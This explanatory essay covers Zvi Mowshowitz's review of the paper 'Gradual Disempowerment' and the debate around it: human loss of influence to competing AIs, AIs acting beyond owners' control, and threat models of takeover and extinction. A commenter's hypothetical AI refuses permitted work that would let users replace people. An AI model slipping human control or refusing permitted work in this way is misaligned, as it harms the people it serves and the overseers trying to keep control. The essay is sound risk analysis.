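# Zvi Mowshowitz's review of "Gradual Disempowerment" (February 2025)

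## What the paper argued and who reviewed it

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* is a review that the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz published in his newsletter in February 2025. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), published a month earlier, had argued that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces them step by step, without any AI or group of AIs seizing power. Mowshowitz declared himself in "violent super-agreement" with the paper, but thought it put its conclusion too mildly. In his view, its arguments were stronger than it made out and did not need all of its premises. He called gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario, meaning what happens if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. Even if developers learn to build AI that does what its developer and user want, he expected people to voluntarily hand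 over more and more power. He thought they were unlikely to survive the result for long, and he knew of no good solution.

The disempowerment is "gradual" only compared with a sudden takeover. Mowshowitz had in mind a fairly small number of years.

### The reviewer

Mowshowitz writes Don't Worry About the Vase, a free newsletter that he describes as now mainly a blog about AI. It usually carries five posts a week, one of them a long roundup of the week's AI news. He is neither an academic nor an AI developer. He studied mathematics at Columbia University, played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally (entering its Hall of Fame in 2007), worked at the trading firm Jane Street Capital and ran MetaMed, a medical research company that closed in 2015. When Patrick McKenzie, host of the Complex Systems podcast episode *Bet on it*, suggested "public intellectual" as a job description,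 Mowshowitz accepted it and added "rogue journalist about AI".

Mowshowitz writes fast, and he warns readers that he cannot fully check everything he publishes. In the review, he quotes a passage of the paper, replies to it and moves on to the next. Most of his replies concern the summary, the core claims and the proposed remedies. He says much less about the paper's detailed treatment of the economy, culture and states, which contains most of the supporting argument.

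Mowshowitz wrote that he had been trying to make a version of the paper's argument for a while, "with little success". He had tried calling it the "Phase 2" problem, meaning how to keep people in control after developers have got AI to behave as intended. His enthusiasm for the paper came partly from relief that somebody had made the case more formally, in a way readers might find more credible than a newsletter.

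### The six claims

The paper has six authors, including Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague and David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims, paraphrased below.

1. Large societal systems, such as governments and markets, shape everyone's future. On the whole they produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
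2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They steer on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also steer without trying, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results might drift away from what people want.
4. These systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people. AIs may follow such incentives more effectively than people do, collecting the rewards and making the outcomes worse.
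5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in another. A company can turn money into influence over regulation, and favourable regulation into more money.
6. If several systems go wrong together, people would probably end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes. In the extreme they could not keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

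Most writing on AI safety uses "alignment" to mean the degree to which an AI does what its developer or user wants. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to societal systems, and their central point is that aligning AIs does not ensure that these systems are aligned. Even if every AI faithfully followed the instructions of the group operating it, humanity could still lose control of its future. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, called this claim slightly counterintuitive when he introduced an interview with Duvenaud.

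The first claim is only that there has been a limit to how badly states and economies could treat people. AI could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues grant that both have seized property, revoked rights and driven people to genocide, sometimes within a few years of seeming stable. But even the worst regimes needed living people to work and fight for them, which left those people some influence, and systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

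Much depends on the condition in the third claim, that AI displaces people from most of their roles. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that decision-makers will come under pressure to allow this and that those who resist will lose to those who don't, but it does not prove that the displacement will happen. In February 2025 that was largely a forecast. The other claims concern what would follow if it did happen.

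### How dependence on people keeps institutions in line

"Gradual Disempowerment" uses "explicit alignment" for voting and buying, and "implicit alignment" for the influence people have simply because a system depends on them. Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. It works differently in each of the three systems.

"Gradual Disempowerment" bases its economic argument on wages. Firms pay workers because they need their labour, then compete to make what those workers want to buy. Kulveit and colleagues put labour at about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending at about 70%. (The two figures overlap because one measures where income comes from and the other where it goes.) If AI did most of the work, wages would dwindle as a source of demand, and a growing share of purchases would come from firms buying chips, electricity and land for further production.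 Output might still rise quickly, but a shrinking share of it would be for households, even if no one intended that.

The paper's mechanism for culture is closer to biology. Beliefs, customs and styles have so far existed only in human minds and spread between people, so a pattern that destroys its hosts tends to die out with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have a handful today. AI systems that write, recommend, converse and keep people company can also carry cultural patterns. A pattern could then spread because it does well among AIs, regardless of its effect on the people exposed to it.

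This seems the weakest of the three mechanisms. Foot-binding and duelling both lasted for centuries. A custom can do great harm without killing off the people who practise it, so the protection that AI would remove was never very strong. Culture matters to the argument mainly because it shapes what people will vote for and put up with.

States depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that relies on taxing its citizens' earnings has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and tolerably content. It also relies on people to carry out its orders, and they can stall or refuse. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI to run its offices and police its streets would have much less reason to care what citizens thought. Citizens might keep the vote, but they would have less leverage to make the government respect the result.

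"Gradual Disempowerment" offers a real-world comparison with rentier states, countries whose governments get most of their income from selling a resource, typically oil, and so have little need to tax the population. Such governments can often avoid bargaining with their citizens over representation. This is the closest thing to a historical test of the argument, but it is inconclusive. Norway already had well-established democratic institutions when it struck oil in 1969, and it has stayed a democracy, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can hold. But oil revenue replaces only taxes, and an oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army. Sufficiently capable AI could replace those people too. The comparison makes it plausible that governments become less responsive to citizens as they depend on them less, but it doesn't show by how much.

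### Why the three would fail together

An obvious reply to the paper is that if markets stop providing for people, people can use politics to fix the problem. Societies have often used one system to repair another. When industrialisation produced brutal working conditions, for example, voters and unions used the state to regulate factories.

Kulveit and colleagues consider the most natural version of that reply, which is redistribution. Suppose AI has made most labour worthless and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can eat, but they now depend on the state instead of the market, just as the state's need for them is falling. A worker can threaten to leave an employer who mistreats him, but someone living on a transfer has no labour to withdraw and can rely only on a vote and whatever goodwill the government still has. Redistribution delays the problem, possibly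 for a long time, but everything then depends on the state remaining aligned with its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies which profit from replacing people have a reason to spend some of that profit on politics and public opinion, to make further replacement easier. If that works, they profit more and have more to spend. AI may also give governments unprecedented control over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for citizens to organise against any of this. The authors therefore doubt that people would simply notice the trend and stop it.

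The fifth claim therefore matters more than its place in the list suggests. If the systems failed independently, each failure would be a familiar policy problem. The catastrophe happens only if they fail together, and the evidence for that is an account of incentives, with no measurement of how strong the links between the systems are. The account is persuasive, but it does not show whether the feedback between, say, corporate wealth and regulation is strong enough to keep escalating or only strong enough to be a nuisance, as it has been for a long time.

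### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though they may remain well off or even become much better off than before. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet their basic needs.

A hypothetical example shows the difference between relative and absolute disempowerment. In an economy with an output of 100, workers receive 60. If AI raises output to 1,000 and the workers' share falls to 10%, they receive 100, so they are richer despite having a smaller share. Most people would accept that bargain, and they might be right to if it lasted. But the remaining 900 belongs to activities that also need land and energy. If those activities bid up the price of both far enough, an income of 100 may no longer cover food and shelter, and the workers would be disempowered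 in absolute terms too.

Cultural change could also disempower people, as prices could. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud imagines a culture in which the resources that sustain one person could instead run perhaps millions of virtual beings, more sympathetic than people and in a sense morally superior to them. Keeping a "legacy human" alive would then begin to look irresponsible. This is speculation that goes far beyond the economic figures, but it shows why "Gradual Disempowerment" treats the comfortable version as unstable, since people with a small share of influence are poorly placed to defend even that share.

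### Earlier models of risk, and the paper's reception

Most work on existential risk from AI has concerned either deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or new bioweapons, or an AI with its own goals that deceives its developers and then abruptly takes over. Gradual disempowerment requires neither, though earlier work had described similar risks. Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) described a world in which AI gets ever better at pursuing whatever institutions can measure, and the measurable goals slowly crowd out what people care about. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents Kulveit and colleagues as giving that prediction further grounding by connecting the incentives for replacing people to the feedback loops that hinder resistance. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) classified society-wide risks from AI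 by who is accountable for them, and included harms that arise from many separate decisions with nobody responsible for the whole. Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished "decisive" AI catastrophes from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken a society's resilience until a shock causes a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues mainly add the idea of implicit alignment, which explains why institutions have served people tolerably well and why that might stop.

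A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in the field. A position paper argues for a view and need not report new experiments, so its acceptance shows that reviewers thought the case worth putting to machine learning researchers, but not that the forecast is correct.

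The idea drew wider attention later. In October 2026, Shaun Raviv's CBS News article *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* presented it as perhaps the hardest such scenario to stop. A day later, Landymore (2026) summarised the CBS piece for the technology site Futurism in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*. Jay Chooi, one of CBS's interviewees, whose company Robocurve evaluates the role of robots in the workplace, put gradual disempowerment at the top of his list of worries.

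Landymore's article relies heavily on individual habits, such as students letting a chatbot do their thinking and hikers getting stranded on a mountain after following an AI's route. Such habits may well speed up disempowerment. But the paper's argument would still hold if people used AI sensibly and kept thinking for themselves, as long as employers and governments needed their abilities less and less.

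## What Mowshowitz accepted, changed and added

### Two phases

Mowshowitz divides the problem of advanced AI into two phases. In Phase 1, developers have to align AI, and somebody has to prevent catastrophic misuse and a range of related failures. Humanity loses if this goes wrong. Otherwise Phase 2 begins, in which AI is more capable than people in essentially every domain, by a growing margin, and people still have to stay in effective control. The one alternative he allows is to give up control on purpose and try to arrange a good future without it. He thinks that would be extremely hard, and that losing control by accident would be worse.

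Mowshowitz calls gradual disempowerment the "baseline" only for worlds that get through Phase 1. He doesn't call it the most likely way for humanity to fail. Suppose, with numbers invented here for illustration, that 60% of futures end in a Phase 1 disaster and 80% of the rest end in gradual disempowerment. Gradual disempowerment would then be the usual outcome for worlds that get through Phase 1, but only 32% of all futures would end that way. Mowshowitz closes the review by calling gradual disempowerment the *good* scenario and adds that humanity may well not get that far.

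Kulveit liked the review but had a reservation about the terminology. In a comment on the copy Mowshowitz posted to the forum LessWrong, he worried that readers would see the phases as a sequence, with alignment first and everything else afterwards. He thought parts of Phase 2 were already interfering with Phase 1. One of his examples was the wish to rouse American patriotism for a life-or-death struggle with China over AI. He thought such forces were much easier to summon than to control, and that some people close to AI development were deluding themselves about how much control they had, or about which "we" AI would be aligned with.

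In the LessWrong discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, one of the authors said that gradual disempowerment raises the risk of an outright AI takeover, much as a race between developers does. This seems right. If AI weakens the same institutions that have to get Phase 1 right, work on Phase 2 can't wait until Phase 1 is finished.

Another reader of Mowshowitz's review thought Phase 2 was really Phase 1 again. In this reader's view, an AI that faithfully serves a badly behaved company or government isn't aligned in the sense that matters, and one truly aligned with humanity would be much less frightening. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Mowshowitz specifies alignment "to a given user and developer" and distinguishes it from solving alignment outright. But an AI aligned with humanity would also need customers. A third reader imagined an AI that refuses any work that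 would let its users replace people, and doubted any company would want one. Phase 2 is a problem because people will mostly pay for AI that does what they ask.

### His amendments to the six claims

Mowshowitz goes through the paper's six core claims, rejects none, and adds a seventh. Most of his changes are in emphasis, but a couple affect the explanation of how disempowerment happens.

Mowshowitz first objects to the claim that present institutions "broadly" satisfy people. He thinks they are often terrible at it, and that they last because modern economies have so much surplus to waste that even a terrible job is good enough. This is a weak criticism of "Gradual Disempowerment", which already concedes in its first footnote that the alignment of societal systems is incomplete.

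As an explanation it is more interesting, partly because it could weaken his own argument. If people get by on surplus, and AI makes the surplus vastly larger, institutions could become much worse and still leave everybody comfortable. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, takes roughly this view in a thread that Kulveit began in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*. He expects so much abundance that welfare programmes, charity, relatives and investments could easily support everyone. Mowshowitz's comment on the fourth claim offers a possible answer. He expects AI to make competition much fiercer and to remove the people who now moderate it, with underperforming AIs being replaced. Such competition tends to use up surplus. He does not estimate whether it would do so faster than AI produced new surplus, which is an empirical question.

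Mowshowitz also doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial, and mentions Mitt Romney's 2012 campaign remark about the 47% of Americans who paid no income tax. Mowshowitz presumably means that they could still vote. This is a poor test of the claim, because Romney was talking about which citizens pay, while the paper's argument is about a state that doesn't need to tax its people's work at all. The American government of 2012 did need to. Oil states are a better test, though an inconclusive one.

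His larger amendment concerns force. He thinks ordinary people have little effective influence, and that what they have comes from what they could do if pushed: strike, vote, rebel or simply not be around to do the work. For him, the most important omission from the third claim in the summary is the ability to rebel physically. The claim does leave this out, but the paper's chapter on states briefly discusses both uprising and revolution, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to prevent a revolution.

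A commenter in Kulveit's thread makes a stronger case for putting force first. The commenter argues that rulers treated the masses badly for most of history, even though they always needed their labour. On this account, treatment improved when firearms made mass armies worthwhile, and it will get worse again once AI weapons make such armies useless. One of the paper's authors replied that one form of power can usually be used to gain another, so a state that doesn't need to tax its people can hire mercenaries to pacify them. The author added that modern armies are fairly small and could already put down much larger revolts if they had the will, but that economic power and culture hold them back. The commenter countered that Russia was trying to raise its population growth to get more soldiers.

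Money does seem able to buy force. But Russia has plenty of oil money and still needs people to shoot the guns, so for now there are limits to what money can replace. Mowshowitz's amendment therefore adds to an argument that is mostly about work. If a country automated its army and police first, its people could lose the protection of being needed to use force, even while nearly all of them still had jobs.

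### The seventh premise

Mowshowitz adds a seventh premise to the six claims. He argues that AIs, and the systems they run, will increasingly act without an owner's direct control, because those who keep control will lose to those who don't. He applies this to individuals, companies and governments. Preventing it would take active coordination, which he expects to be very difficult. The six claims mostly concern people whose work nobody needs any more, which is a separate problem from owners losing control. A company could replace its entire workforce with AI and still do exactly what its shareholders wanted. Mowshowitz spelled out the premise after reading a response to the paper by the economist Tyler Cowen, who assumed that people would own the AIs.

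Mowshowitz says the premise is "not explicitly in the paper", which is true of the paper's six claims but a little unfair to the rest of it. In their chapter on the economy, Kulveit and colleagues describe the pressure to delegate decisions to AI and raise the possibility of AIs that "own themselves". Later they argue that the incentive to delegate remains whatever the law says. But Mowshowitz is right to make the idea a premise, because without it the argument could end with a few people owning everything, which would be dreadful for most other people but would leave humans in charge.

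Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has come to a similar view. Its *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* forecasts that it will become "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible" to avoid deferring to AIs on more and more decisions. Redwood therefore plans for almost complete deference as one of the main strategies for managing the risks from AI, preferably to AIs not much more capable than the job requires. This second forecast makes the premise look less eccentric, but neither forecast is evidence of what companies do when they have a choice.

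Mowshowitz says that gradual disempowerment could happen without AIs being misaligned, disobeying or misunderstanding their instructions, revolting, or colluding against people. An AI that someone tells to make as much money as possible and then leaves alone could avoid all four failures, provided that "aligned" means aligned with the person giving the instruction. Individual AIs could therefore pass tests for deception or disobedience while the problem got worse.

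### How far competition gets the argument

In an example with invented numbers, two firms start out the same size. One has people approve every important decision and grows 5% a year. The other leaves its decisions to AI and grows 15%. After 20 years the slower firm is 2.65 times its original size and the faster one 16.4 times. The slower firm's share of their joint resources has fallen from half to about 14%, although no AI has disobeyed anyone and nobody has taken anything from anybody.

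The slower firm has grown much richer but lost most of its relative influence. It would become poorer in absolute terms if, for example, the price of the land and energy it needs rose by more than 5% a year.

The example assumes that human approval lowers growth by ten percentage points, which is the point most in dispute. If it lowered growth by only one point, so that the firms grew 14% and 15% a year, the slower one would still hold about 46% after 20 years. In a business where a single unchecked mistake can be ruinous, the losses that human approval prevents might even outweigh the growth it gives up. The example also doesn't specify who controls the faster firm. If its owners can still tell it to stop, some people have gained on others, but humanity as a whole has lost nothing. Competition can explain why keeping control puts owners at a disadvantage, but the seventh premise also requires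 that they be unable to take it back.

Mowshowitz also thinks twenty years is too slow. After five years at the original rates, the slower firm would still hold 39%. For its share to fall to 14% in that time, the faster firm would have to grow about 51% a year. Individual companies have grown that fast, but he is describing a whole civilisation.

### Superintelligence and the point of no return

He gets that speed by assuming superintelligence, meaning AI that becomes far better than people at everything relevant, including persuasion. People who insist on staying in the loop then lose in the marketplace and in any contest for resources. He asks how the weaker side has fared when the gap was much smaller, among humans or between humans and other species, and answers "Not well." Kulveit and colleagues argue that even incremental improvements in AI could undermine human influence, and that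 this could plausibly lead to human extinction. They see a substantial risk of eventual disempowerment, while he treats it as the default outcome within years, with extinction probable not long after.

Mowshowitz's version of the argument has a stronger conclusion than the paper's and needs stronger assumptions. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming soon can reject it and still accept most of the paper. His version may seem simpler to readers who already expect superintelligence, because it depends much less on exactly how markets, culture and states affect one another. Mowshowitz separately disagrees with Cowen and others about whether disempowerment would end in extinction.

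Mowshowitz distinguishes the doom of everybody dying from an earlier kind, the point of no return, after which no plausible course of action restores human control, even if people live on for years. He describes this second kind with the poker term "drawing dead", which means holding a hand that cannot win whatever card comes next. He thinks this is at least partly a continuum, but that it still makes sense to speak of a point after which no plausible path to victory remains.

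Mowshowitz discussed two forecasts from early 2025. Davidad, an AI safety researcher, put an irrecoverable loss of control 1 to 5 years away, through economic competition or what he called "psychological parasitism". He put human extinction 10 to 20 years away, partly because robotics is difficult and AIs would still need people for physical work. Mowshowitz found this timeline plausible. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that gradual disempowerment could happen over 5 to 10 years. The two forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because Todd estimated how long the process would take, while Davidad estimated how far away the outcomes were. Mowshowitz thought the point of no return could easily arrive sooner than Todd's range suggests.

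He even considered that the point of no return might have passed already. A few weeks before the review, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released r1, a reasoning model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone could download. Mowshowitz thought it "not impossible" that with r1 in circulation humanity had no way out that it was "plausibly willing to take". He worried that the remaining ways out might require more than people would agree to, not that r1 itself could overpower anyone. This is a judgement about politics, and political will can change quickly. It is also very hard to check. By definition, life can go on much as before after the point of no return, so the lack of a visible catastrophe in the following years is little evidence either way.

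*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a later LessWrong post, raises the possibility that AIs given control of decisions might hand it back, and recommends keeping human institutions intact for that reason. The advice is sensible, and the possibility shows that people could give up decisions without passing the point of no return. But it is less reassuring in Mowshowitz's scenario, where many AIs with separate goals compete, because an AI that handed its decisions back to people would fall behind the others, just as a firm that did so would.

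### Whether people would let it happen

All of this assumes that AI keeps advancing and that people do not stop it. Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, disputes that assumption in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms, but doesn't discuss Mowshowitz. He argues that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress and include only feedback that makes matters worse. Disruptive technology, he points out, has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He sees early signs of similar resistance in strikes over AI in the creative industries, and notes that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

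Jedlička also argues that people could react before the technology arrives. He calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life that happens because people expect a technological threshold and act as if it were already on its way. A widely believed forecast of disempowerment could then help prevent it.

The charge of assuming uninterrupted progress only partly applies to Mowshowitz. His baseline assumes that nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, so a revolt that halted AI development wouldn't contradict it, though the baseline would be of little use if something usually interrupted it. Jedlička's complaint about feedback applies to him more directly, because his account of Phase 2 is a single vicious circle in which every concession to AI leads to another. Although he discusses at length why resistance would be difficult, he says very little about what people would do when they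 saw disempowerment coming.

Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the United States, China and the European Union are likely to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. The seventh premise implies that a bloc that kept people in charge would fall behind. As with the two firms, though, a bloc could fall behind and still survive, and it might accept a smaller share of the world economy if it could still feed and defend itself.

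The disagreement is largely about timing. Jedlička grants that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest or revolution suddenly broke out, and that a state might suppress such an uprising and come out of it stronger. These concessions weaken his case against Mowshowitz more than they would weaken a case against a slower version of the argument, because in Mowshowitz's scenario people lose the ability to rebel as their work becomes unnecessary. Rebels in the first years could withhold work that the state still needed in its factories and army, but they would have lost that leverage after the point of no return.

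## Whether people who own obedient AIs would keep control

People who can no longer bargain by withholding their labor might still own the machines that do the work. Landlords have influence without working, and shareholders can live well off companies they don't understand. If people own the AIs and the AIs obey them, it isn't obvious why people would lose anything except their jobs. Several critics of the gradual disempowerment argument make some version of this point, including the economist Tyler Cowen and some alignment researchers who think AI may well be catastrophic for other reasons.

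### Cowen's objections

Cowen responded to the paper in February 2025 with *Gradual Empowerment?*, a short post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen but said he was "very far from convinced".

Mowshowitz asks when humans were ever in control. He concedes that no single body ever was, but says that people were until recently the most powerful optimisers on the planet. Their preferences shaped events more than anything else did, he says, though some people's counted far more than others'. He adds that institutions that strayed too far from those preferences broke down because they needed people's cooperation.

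This reply works, and it turns Cowen's question into an argument for the paper. If nobody was in control, people did well because institutions had reasons to serve them, and it matters a great deal whether those reasons survive. Cowen has a point about the phrase "losing control", which suggests that humanity once had control. People stand to lose the ability to penalize institutions that ignore them.

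Cowen also notes that people were already cloning DeepSeek "for ridiculously small sums of money", so he expects a fairly decentralised future with plenty of human ownership. Mowshowitz accepts all of this. He wants people to think through a scenario in which everyone has a superintelligence in their pocket that obeys only them, while companies and governments have more powerful ones. Under his seventh premise, those who kept people in charge of decisions would still lose to those who didn't.

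Distributing AIs among many owners doesn't remove the pressure to delegate decisions to them, and more competitors might even increase it. But Mowshowitz concludes too quickly that owners who delegate will lose ownership. An owner who insists on approving every trade falls behind competitors, but it is much less clear why an owner who checks nothing for ten years and then collects the money would do so.

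Mowshowitz refers Cowen to the history of slavery but doesn't say which part. Perhaps he means that slave owners sometimes let skilled slaves hire out their own time, and even buy their freedom, because close supervision was expensive. But those owners took a share of the earnings, and most slaves never gained their freedom this way. If anything, the example suggests that ownership can last long after day-to-day supervision ends.

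Cowen's remaining objection is about collusion. He says that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a society that unites against him, with or without AI, but that this hardly ever happens because people don't collude enough to extract much from him. He sees no reason to expect AIs in China and America to collude against humans either, and thinks "checks and balances forever" is more likely. Mowshowitz replies that this has nothing to do with the paper, which never uses the word "collusion". Its argument relies on competition. Mowshowitz thinks people would have to collude against the AIs to keep any influence.

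Mowshowitz is right about the paper, but that doesn't answer Cowen's objection. Cowen also suggests that people would be safe because rivals restrain one another, and rivalry might protect people from dangers that don't involve collusion. Mowshowitz replies that rivalry among AIs would protect people no more than checks and balances among humans protect monkeys. Competing AIs wouldn't be in charge either, he says, and none of them could hold back when competition favoured using the resources that people live on.

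The monkeys are a poor comparison, because they own nothing. Rivalry protects people who have something the rivals want. A worker can leave a bad employer because another one wants his labour, and AI-run banks would presumably compete for a rich person's deposits as banks do now. So Cowen's checks and balances might protect people with property but do very little for people without it. Rivals might also collude. Prussia, Russia and Austria distrusted one another in 1772 but still agreed to partition Poland, partly so that none of them would gain on the others.

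### Whether selfishness would be enough

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously but doubts this route to disempowerment. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he argued that if developers can align an AI to an individual at little extra cost, ordinary selfishness will keep some people in power. Shareholders, directors and officials would ask their AIs whether a new arrangement threatened their power and reject it if it did, without needing to coordinate with anybody. Greenblatt doesn't mind AIs making the decisions, so long as people ultimately spend the profits. Duvenaud called Greenblatt's argument an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed.

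A defender of the paper replied by imagining two competing groups of people and AIs. The people in group A ask their AIs to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The people in group B ask for the same, but only if they are guaranteed to stay in charge. If only the more powerful group survives, the defender expects it to be group A, but its people will no longer be in charge.

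Greenblatt asked why A and B couldn't both survive, and why B's condition should put B at much of a disadvantage. B's AIs could seek power exactly as A's do, let B's people decide what the resources are eventually for, and use a tiny fraction of them to keep those people alive.

He also tried some rough numbers. Suppose A and B are AI companies, the leader takes everything, and B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. If alignment is already solved, B wins about half the time. If it isn't, B might stop for a month to work on it, with a 50% chance of success. To still win, B must have started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. B therefore wins with its people in control 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6 of the time, a third of its original chance. This is a large loss, but B suffers it only once, and it results from a failure to align AI, which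 is a Phase 1 problem.

Greenblatt thought the disagreement came down to whether keeping AIs aligned is a one-time cost or a perpetual one. This seems right. A group that loses half its resources once still has the other half, but one that loses 1% relative to its rivals every year has 37% of its original position after a century and less than 1% after five centuries. The paper's defender gave a decent reason to expect a recurring cost, which is that even a perfectly aligned AI is risky to trust until somebody has checked it, and thorough checking may always be expensive. Companies willing to skip it would gain a little with every new model. Nobody in the exchange had evidence of how large that gain would be.

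### From lost influence to extinction

Mowshowitz moves quickly from people losing influence to people going extinct. He says that most people will be unable to produce enough to justify the physical inputs that sustain them. But keeping people alive doesn't have to be profitable if somebody with resources wants to do it, and Greenblatt thinks it would be cheap. He put the cost of feeding everyone at about 1% of world output. That looks low, since it comes to roughly $140 per person a year and farming alone makes up about 4% of world output. The difference hardly matters, though, if AI makes the economy many times larger. A critic objected that keeping people as comfortable as they are today would take more like 100% of present output, but that too would be only 1% of output if the economy grew a hundredfold.

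The critic then compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One spends half on a person and half on five AI workers, while its rival employs ten AI workers. Investors back the rival, and the first company goes bankrupt. Greenblatt accepted that everyone might quickly be out of work, but claimed that some people would keep control and could cheaply support the rest. The critic agreed that this was possible but asked whether it would last, since a country that paid its citizens an income might lose to one that spent everything on power.

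That is a better argument, but the cost of supporting a fixed population shrinks as a share of a growing economy, so a country that paid it would fall behind by less each year. This might not hold if the population grew rapidly or if land and energy prices rose as fast as the economy.

Duvenaud expects scarcity of that kind. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin asked him why owning the AIs wouldn't be strong protection. Duvenaud said there might be a long and fairly comfortable period first, and that the frightening phase would begin once the machine economy had doubled enough times to make some basic resource scarce. Even then, he said he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't keep collecting some small rent forever. He still put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, but he defined doom as the destruction of much of what humanity values, which some people could survive.

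His historical examples also suggest that the owners would survive. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy had the land and the political connections, but it mostly failed to share in the new wealth. Kings who once owned everything became figureheads. Both groups lost a great deal of influence, but the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer, as far as Duvenaud knows, and the British royal family still has its palaces.

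For everyone to die, people would have to lose all their property, or those who kept it would have to stop caring whether the rest lived. Either could happen. One commenter expects that rich people and governments could easily afford to keep humanity alive but would rather spend the money on something else, such as simulations of humanity's greatest moments. That is a guess about their tastes, and the economic argument does little to support it, so Mowshowitz's case for extinction is much weaker than his case for lost influence.

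In Greenblatt's alternative, billions of people would depend on the goodwill of a few who didn't need them. He thinks it pretty plausible that more than half of humanity would die in conflicts during the transition, even without misaligned AI, and he doesn't expect the typical person to find his argument reassuring.

### Whether better servants would help people cooperate

A LessWrong commenter on Mowshowitz's review argued that corrigible AI would solve gradual disempowerment. A corrigible AI, in this sense, acts as an extension of its user and accepts correction rather than pursuing its own goals. The commenter compared using one to having prosthetic legs rather than being carried, and argued that people with such AIs would not fall behind because they would become more capable along with them. The commenter admitted that nobody yet had a technical plan for building one. Greenblatt agreed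 with the objection but pointed out that "Gradual Disempowerment" does not.

Duvenaud confirmed this, writing that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, those representatives might fail to solve important collective action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. He was unsure whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

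His first example is an arms race between neighbouring states, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it. They might also rush to commit to threats before the other side could, or less sophisticated ones might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal in case it was a trap.

An AI's loyalty alone doesn't guarantee its owner a good outcome, as an invented example shows. Suppose two states get 3 points each if both stop arming and 1 each if both continue, while a state that arms alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Arming gains a state one point whatever the other does, so a perfectly loyal adviser who could not influence the other state would recommend it. If both states followed that advice, each would end up with 1 point instead of 3. Better advisers help if they can change the situation, for instance by designing an agreement that each side can check.

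It is an open question whether people who own obedient AIs could coordinate to keep control. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, considers both possibilities in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). To trust a promise made by another country's AI, a country's own AI might have to inspect that AI's code and training data. The other country would refuse, because it couldn't yet trust the inspector. But only a few states and companies lead in AI, and they will deal with one another repeatedly, which gives each a reason to keep its word. Davidson thinks coordination would probably not be too hard if alignment were solved. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that even parties who want to cooperate have to agree on how to split the gains, and that there is often no clearly correct way to do it.

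Duvenaud's other example is monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of them have human representatives who sincerely work on their behalf. Those representatives can't create wealth as well as people who work for themselves, so they become a small and rather powerless constituency. The government and private companies keep taxing the forest or bidding for it. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent.

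The monkey analogy is less convincing than the arms race argument. A monkey that owned forest land would get richer as the land's price rose, so it would be ruined only if it sold too early or somebody taxed it off the land. A good representative would warn it against selling too early, so the outcome would depend on whether the monkeys' property rights protected them from such taxation. Duvenaud says that the analogy is complicated and invites people to point out where it fails.

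### Davidson's reclassification

Davidson mainly objects that gradual disempowerment may not be a separate risk. He thinks the most convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated in a few people. He grants that all humans could lose power to aligned AIs, but guesses that this is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

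Davidson argues that if wages disappear, all income goes to the owners of capital, who for now are human. AIs might earn wages of their own, but they are easy to copy, so competition could push those wages down to roughly the cost of running them. Competition also doesn't require owners to give their capital away. An owner can let an AI make as much money as possible without any oversight and still keep the proceeds, a possibility that Mowshowitz's reply to Cowen neglects. Davidson also finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose power if they had truthful AIs to warn them.

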